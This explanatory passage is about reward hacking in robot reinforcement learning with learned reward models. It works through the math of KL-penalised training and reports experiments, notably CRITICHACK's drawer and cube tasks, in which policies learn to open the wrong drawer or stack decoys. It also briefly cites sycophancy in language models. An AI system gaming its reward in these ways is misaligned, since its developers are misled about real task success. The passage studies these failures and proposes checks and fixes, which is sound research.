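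Robometer's success on the two-stage task depended on a separate vision-language model, which divided the instruction into stages so that Robometer could judge them one at a time. This keeps each judgement short, but every stage adds another chance of error. If each judgement has an independent 90% chance of being correct, all of them will be correct 81% of the time for a two-stage task and 59% for a five-stage task.

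## What training does to an imperfect success measure

A reward model's error rate depends on which rollouts it judges, as the slipping gripper example showed. Training a policy on the model's scores changes those rollouts by making high-scoring behaviour more common, including any failures that the model wrongly scores highly. Reward hacking of a learned reward usually begins this way.

Hand-written rewards have the same weakness. Popov and colleagues' simulated arm, for example, flipped a brick over instead of lifting it. An engineer can find the faulty term by reading the formula, but a learned reward is a network with billions of weights, so engineers can usually find its mistakes only by examining its scores.

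### The best policy under a penalty

Many training methods subtract a penalty for departing from the initial policy $\pi_0$, which keeps the robot close to behaviour that people have already seen. If $r(\tau)$ is the score of rollout $\tau$, the policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[r(\tau)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}\right].$$

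The KL divergence is 0 when the two policies are identical and grows as they move apart. A large $\beta$ means a heavy penalty and little change. The best policy has a simple form:

$$\pi_\beta(\tau) = \frac{\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{\tau}\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}.$$

To see why, solve this formula for $r(\tau)$ and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

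$$\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta).$$

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second reaches its maximum, 0, when $\pi = \pi_\beta$. The best policy is therefore $\pi_\beta$, which multiplies the initial probability of each rollout by $\exp(\text{score}/\beta)$, then divides by $Z$ so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a robot has to open the middle drawer, and $\beta$ is 0.3. The table uses made-up starting shares and scores.

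| Outcome | Share before | Score | $e^{r/\beta}$ | Share × $e^{r/\beta}$ | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 20% | 0.80 | 14.4 | 2.88 | 48% |
| Wrong-object failure | 15% | 0.75 | 12.2 | 1.83 | 31% |
| Other failure | 65% | 0.20 | 1.9 | 1.27 | 21% |

The success rate more than doubles, and so does the rate at which the robot opens the wrong drawer. Yet the reward model ranks every success above every failure, so it would score perfectly on a ranking test.

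Wrong-object failures increase because they score far above the average rollout. When $\beta$ is large, the share $p_\beta(c)$ of an outcome $c$ changes according to

$$\left.\frac{\partial \log p_\beta(c)}{\partial(1/\beta)}\right|_{1/\beta = 0} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r \mid c] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r].$$

Training makes an outcome more common if its average score is above the average of all rollouts, which is 0.40 in the example. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the same condition for language models that learn to agree with a user's false beliefs.

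With a smaller $\beta$, the result depends on which outcome scores highest. The next table compares the original example with one in which wrong-object failures score 0.85, slightly more than successes.

| $\beta$ | Success / wrong object, if wrong-object failures score 0.75 | Success / wrong object, if they score 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 48% / 31% | 43% / 38% |
| 0.1 | 68% / 31% | 45% / 55% |
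| 0.02 | 94% / 6% | 10% / 90% |

In the first case, enough training eventually drives out the wrong-object failures. In the second, success rises at first and then collapses.

The effect of training depends on the initial policy as much as on the reward model, so the same reward model can be harmful for a weak policy and harmless for a good one. Suppose a better policy starts with 90% successes, 4% wrong-object failures and 6% other failures, with the same scores as in the original example. The average score is then 0.76. Wrong-object failures score slightly below that, so training with $\beta = 0.3$ reduces their share from 4% to 3.6%.

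### Opening the wrong drawer

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) reported this pattern in robots trained with current reward models. The simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 millimetres out. A failed attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot pulled the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further out. The researchers took both measurements from the simulator's state, which the reward models never saw.

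The starting policy, trained on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. They then trained it by reinforcement learning for 5,040 attempts, with Robometer's final probability of success as the reward. As a control, they repeated the training with the simulator's measure of how far the robot had opened the middle drawer as the reward. The starting policy, learning algorithm and amount of training stayed the same, so any consistent difference had to come from the reward. The table shows changes in percentage points over 512 test attempts, averaged over three to five training runs.

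| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published practice method | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Simulator's measure of completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Wrong-object failures rose by 9.2 to 13.5 points in all five Robometer runs, compared with changes of −0.4 to +4.1 points in the control runs. The success rate also rose, from 17% to 27%, so a developer who tracked only that rate would have concluded that the training was working.

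Robometer's published method rewards the robot at each step with a progress score minus 1, and ends the attempt once the probability of success passes 0.6. In a related experiment on the drawer task, the probability passed 0.6 in 89% of attempts that opened the wrong drawer but only 73% of real successes. This happened on average at step 236 of 300 for the wrong drawer and step 295 for the right one, so the robot received a smaller total penalty for opening the wrong drawer.

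Liang and colleagues, who developed Robometer, found in experiments on a real arm that practice with its scores taught the policy to avoid moving the wrong object. They also reported that RoboReward encouraged such mistakes. Luo and colleagues found that Robometer can cause them too, and that they can increase while success is rising.

The effect also appeared on a real robot. Luo and colleagues ran the simulator-trained policies on a Franka arm in front of a cabinet with the same dimensions as the simulated one, with 120 attempts per condition. The initial policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of attempts, the policies trained with Robometer in 24.2%, and those trained with the simulator's measure in 10.0%. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the simulator's measure. The 95% interval for the difference in wrong-drawer rates between the two rewards is about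 4 to 25 percentage points, so the size of the difference is uncertain but its direction is fairly clear.

### Why the accuracy test missed it

On the initial policy's simulated rollouts, Robometer separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.850. Against wrong-object failures alone, the figure was 0.539, little better than guessing. The overall figure is a weighted average:

$$A_{\text{all}} = \lambda\,A_{\text{wrong}} + (1-\lambda)\,A_{\text{other}},$$

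where $\lambda$ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object. Of the 424 failures, 72 did, so $\lambda$ is 0.17. Robometer scored 0.914 against the other failures, and $0.17 \times 0.539 + 0.83 \times 0.914 = 0.850$. Most failures were easy to recognise because the robot had achieved very little, and these hid the poor result on the wrong drawer.

Robometer gave wrong-object failures an average score of 0.61 and successes an average of 0.64. Both were well above the average of 0.32 for all rollouts, as in the worked example.

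To diagnose Robometer's errors, the researchers rescored the same videos with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", all the scores fell almost to zero. With "open the top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer still scored higher (0.75) than those that opened the top one (0.60). Robometer could distinguish opening a drawer from a different task, but not the correct drawer from the wrong one. RoboReward made the same error. Luo and colleagues recommend training reward models on more examples of the right action performed on the wrong object in the same scene.

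### A prediction made before training

The formula uses only the initial policy's rollouts and their scores, so researchers can use it to predict the effect of training. Luo and colleagues did this for a second task, stacking a bright red cube on a wooden block. In a wrong-object failure, the robot instead stacked a decoy cube, which was either blue or nearly the same red.

The initial policy chose a cube largely by its position, so a decoy stack replaced a correct stack rather than another kind of failure. Decoy scores therefore needed to be compared with the scores of correct stacks, not with the average across rollouts. Robometer scored stacks higher when they used the cube in the second position, whichever cube it was. With the near-red decoy in that position, decoy stacks averaged 0.67 and correct ones 0.55. The researchers predicted that training would increase decoy stacks in this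 arrangement but not in two others.

All three predictions were correct. In the first arrangement, decoy stacks rose from 20% to 69% of attempts. In the other two, they fell from 18% to 0%, and success rose to 88% and 84%. One of those two was the first arrangement with the cubes swapped. A developer who tested only that one would have thought the reward was excellent.

The researchers also ran many smaller experiments in which training could only choose among 24 fixed sources of random variation in the robot's movements. The formula applies almost exactly in this setup. Across 26 settings, the rank correlation between predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures was 0.89. In the drawer settings that used Robometer, the measured change had a correlation of 0.80 with the gap between the average score of wrong-object failures and the average score of all rollouts. Its correlation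 with the AUROC of successes against wrong-object failures was only 0.10, so the AUROC was nearly useless as a warning.

Success also fell sharply in two of these drawer experiments. In one, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54.

The formula is less exact for ordinary training because it only accounts for changes in how often existing behaviours occur, while a policy can also learn new ones. For the main drawer experiment, the formula predicted a 7.2-point increase in wrong-object failures, but the measured increase over eight runs was 10.2 points.

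The evidence comes from two tasks, each with a distractor nearby, and from policies that mostly failed at the start. It shows that the problem occurs with current reward models, but not how often it would occur in ordinary household tasks.

### Rising scores without any success

In the drawer experiments, the robot at least got better at its task. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, June 2026) describes a worse case. A simulated robot had to fit a nut over a peg, and its only reward was a general vision-language model's yes-or-no judgement of success. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task in any of five runs. The model often judged the task complete too early, for example when the robot had only picked up the nut.

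The formula helps explain this result. If the initial policy never succeeds, its share of successes is 0, and multiplying it by any factor still gives 0. The robot would have to discover how to succeed during training, but it already receives a full reward for lifting the nut.

*SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng et al., 2026) compared reward models on 40 tasks for which the robot started with random movements. The paper distinguishes two ways training can fail. In reward hacking, predicted progress is high but true success is low. In what the paper calls signal-limited failure, both are low because the scores are too flat or noisy for the robot to learn from. GPT-5 and the Gemini models tested, all from 2025, failed mainly through reward hacking. The paper's own model, also called SOLE-R1, more often produced signal-limited failures. Robots trained with it reached at least 50% success on 24 tasks,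 compared with 7 for GPT-5.

When Schroeder and colleagues trained their model only on expert videos, reward hacking increased substantially because the model gave high scores to states that merely looked close to the goal. Some of the hacking may have come from using the progress score itself as the reward at every step, which encourages a robot to delay finishing.

### Low average error is not enough

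Luo and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Fluri and colleagues (2025), who showed that a learned reward can have low prediction error and still lead to a policy with high regret. Regret is the difference in true reward between the best possible policy and the trained one.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the correct score is 0.9 for an open drawer and 0.1 for a shut one. A reward model scores every rollout correctly except those in which the arm's shadow makes a shut drawer look open, which it scores as 1. These make up 0.1% of the initial policy's rollouts, so the average error is only 0.0009. Another 30% are successes, and the rest are ordinary failures.

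With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy succeeds 99% of the time and produces the shadow in 0.9% of rollouts. With $\beta = 0.01$, it succeeds 1.3% of the time and produces the shadow in 98.7% of rollouts. This second policy's average true reward is 0.11, compared with 0.9 for a policy that always succeeds. The reward model hasn't changed, but its average error has risen from 0.0009 to 0.89.

In general, if $\hat r$ is the model's score and $r$ is now the correct one,

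$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,|\hat r - r| \;\le\; \max_\tau \frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\,|\hat r - r|.$$

If training makes some rollouts up to N times more common, the success measure's error can also grow up to N times. In the example, training makes the shadow almost 1,000 times more common. A low error in testing therefore guarantees a low error after training only if training doesn't make any rollout much more common, and that restriction also limits how much the policy can improve.

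A penalty for departing from the initial policy doesn't always solve the problem. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) treats a reward as the sum of true utility and an error. If extreme errors are common enough (a heavy-tailed distribution), a policy can earn an arbitrarily high reward despite the penalty while being hardly more useful than the initial policy. The penalty works if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility. The first result doesn't apply directly to Robometer, because scores between 0 and 1 can't have heavy tails. The second doesn't apply either, because Robometer's errors are concentrated in one kind of failure and so aren't independent of what the robot achieves.

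Even a perfectly accurate ranking can be a poor basis for training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) proves for language models that training is slow if the reward model gives nearly the same score to all the initial policy's likely outputs. The paper's lower bound on training time is proportional to the variance of those scores to the power of $-1/3$. If the gaps between scores shrink tenfold, the variance falls a hundredfold and the bound becomes about 4.6 times as long. Rescaling all the scores can correct for this when the whole scale is too narrow. It doesn't help when a model uses the full range across many tasks but barely distinguishes between one robot's attempts to open a drawer, which would be a signal-limited failure.

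### Checking the initial policy's rollouts

Luo and colleagues turned their formula into a test that a developer can run before training.

1. Run the initial policy a few hundred times.
2. Label each rollout as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every rollout with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the rollouts they could replace.

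The test took 120 to 512 rollouts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. Its prediction was correct in all nine main experiments, and the researchers made seven of the predictions before training. The test also works on real video. On the Franka arm, Robometer gave the initial policy's wrong-object failures an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all rollouts, so the test would have given a warning.

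The developer needs labels and has to know which failures to look for. In the shadow example, 512 rollouts would have a 60% chance of containing no shadow. The result also applies only to one policy, one task and one arrangement of objects, as the swapped cubes showed.

A robot company could run this test before releasing a policy. At 30 seconds per video, one person could label 512 rollouts in a little over four hours. But a single household robot would need more than eight months to collect 512 rollouts of a task it does twice a day. The company could combine rollouts from many homes, but the average might hide problems that a furniture arrangement causes in only a few of them.

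If the reward fails the test, shortening the training is not a solution. From a second starting policy, the full training raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8. Stopping after a quarter of that training limited the rise in wrong-object failures to 0.7 points, but success rose by only 1.1 points.

### Putting the other objects back

Luo and colleagues' fix removes the evidence that misleads the reward model, Robometer. After each simulated attempt, they return every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, render the images again and give them to Robometer. If the robot was told to open the middle drawer but opened the upper one, the new images show both drawers shut, so the attempt looks like a failure.

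This lowered the average score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, while successes still scored 0.61. Training then raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9 points, about the same as with the simulator's own measure. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, success rose from 19% to 82% and the decoy stacks disappeared. On the real arm, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of attempts and succeeded in 18.3%.

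To check that moving the objects back caused the improvement, the researchers rendered the images again without doing so, and the failures still increased. They also tried giving no reward whenever the robot moved another object by more than a millimetre. That failed on the drawer task because the robot had nudged another drawer in 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes. Training reduced successes from 88 to 25 in 512 attempts.

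The repair needs no labels, but it needs a simulator that can reset individual objects. A developer with such a simulator could often measure success directly, as the control reward did. Re-rendering is therefore most useful where a success test is hard to write but the objects named in the instruction are easy to list. But if the robot knocks over a glass on the way to the drawer, the new images show the glass standing, so the reward can't penalise the accident.

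A robot in a kitchen can't reset the scene like this. It could try to edit its camera images, but it would first have to identify which drawer the instruction refers to, which is what Robometer gets wrong. A deployed robot can benefit from the repair only through a policy trained in simulation beforehand.

### Stricter thresholds

Developers can instead require more confidence before counting a rollout as a success. This misses more real successes, but the reduction in false positives often matters more. Suppose 20% of rollouts succeed. If a yes-or-no reward misses half the successes but never accepts a failure, strong training can still bring the success rate close to 100%, because all the rewarded rollouts are successes. If the reward accepts every success but also accepts failures that make up 10% of all rollouts, a third of the rewarded rollouts are failures, and the same training leads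 to a success rate of about 67%.

In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) improved the policy π0.5 by running it inside a learned video model and training it on the imagined rollouts that a vision-language model judged successful. When asked for a plain yes or no on 40 human-labelled rollouts, this judge accepted 23, of which 8 were failures. They therefore accepted a rollout only if the probability of "yes" was above 0.8, and report that this substantially reduced false positives.

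After two rounds, the policy's average success rate on five kinds of real task had risen from 46% to 87%. A policy trained only on successful real rollouts reached 75%. Besides using the threshold, the researchers had fine-tuned the judge on people's verdicts from the first round, which included 50 real rollouts for each kind of task.

A stricter threshold doesn't help if the model gives failures very high scores. Luo and colleagues used Robometer's scores to rank 20,992 drawer rollouts from the second starting policy and the policies trained from it. The results below count only successes and wrong-object failures, which together filled all the top places.

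| Rollouts accepted | Successes | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Top 256 | 100 | 156 |
| Top 64 | 23 | 41 |
| Top 16 | 3 | 13 |

Raising the threshold here increases the share of wrong-object failures from 61% to 81%. A deployed robot needs nothing extra to apply a threshold, but finding out whether a higher one makes the reward better or worse requires labelled rollouts.

### Prompts tuned on demonstrations

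Gumbsch and colleagues keep the vision-language model unchanged and improve its instruction. They collect 3 to 20 demonstrations of a task, and a person marks when each one reaches success. They then cut each demonstration off at every time step, which produces many clips of unfinished work and a few of completed work. A second model sees where the current instruction led to wrong judgements and proposes a new one. The program keeps the new instruction if it improves

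$$\text{TNR} + 0.01 \times \text{TPR},$$

where TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the judge rejects and TPR the share of completed clips that it accepts. This gives false positives 100 times the weight of missed successes. It also creates a trap, because an instruction that makes the judge reject everything scores 1.00, only just below the perfect 1.01. The researchers therefore repeat the search from several starting points and keep the best result.

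Across the simulated tasks, the tuned instructions led to better policies than other ways of using vision-language models as rewards. They also let a real robot learn to put a lid on a pot, with 20 demonstrations. The extra work happens before practice begins, so it doesn't slow scoring.

An owner could provide a few demonstrations and mark the moment of success, so this repair is realistic for a household robot. But the clips show the earlier stages of successful attempts, not real failures. If every demonstration opens the middle drawer, none of the clips shows the robot opening the top one. Better wording also can't help if the relevant words don't affect the model's score. Luo and colleagues tried subtracting Robometer's score for "open the top drawer" from its score for "open the middle drawer", but the difference ranked wrong-object failures above successes.

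### Human spot checks

People can also watch a sample of the rollouts that the reward model accepted. After training with Robometer, about 27% of the simulated drawer rollouts were successes and 25% were wrong-object failures. If Robometer accepted both equally often, nearly half the accepted rollouts would show the wrong drawer. A person who watched ten accepted rollouts would then have less than a 1% chance of seeing only real successes.

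Spot checks are especially useful during training because training makes the reward model's mistakes more common. The shadow in the earlier example would be hard to find among the initial policy's rollouts, but after strong training it would appear in almost all of them. The person checking needs to record what the robot did, not just whether the success rate rose.

The results can also be used to train a second judge. Luo and colleagues trained a small classifier on 384 drawer rollouts labelled by the simulator, including some from policies that had already learned to exploit a learned reward. From the second starting policy, training with the classifier raised success by 15.8 points and lowered wrong-object failures by 1.2 points, though that decrease is too small to distinguish from no change. Training with Robometer had raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8. But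 the classifier worked for only one task, and at 384 labels per task, a robot with 100 chores would need about 38,000 labels.

A company whose thousand home robots produce 200,000 rollouts a day could check a random sample of 200 that the reward model accepted. If 2% of accepted rollouts were false positives of one kind, the sample would have a 98% chance of including at least one. Owners would have to let strangers watch videos of their homes. Reviewers who see only the robot's images can also be fooled, as people were by the simulated hand that seemed to grasp a ball. An owner who finds the wrong drawer open has better evidence than the reviewer or the reward model, and can report the mistake without sharing any video.
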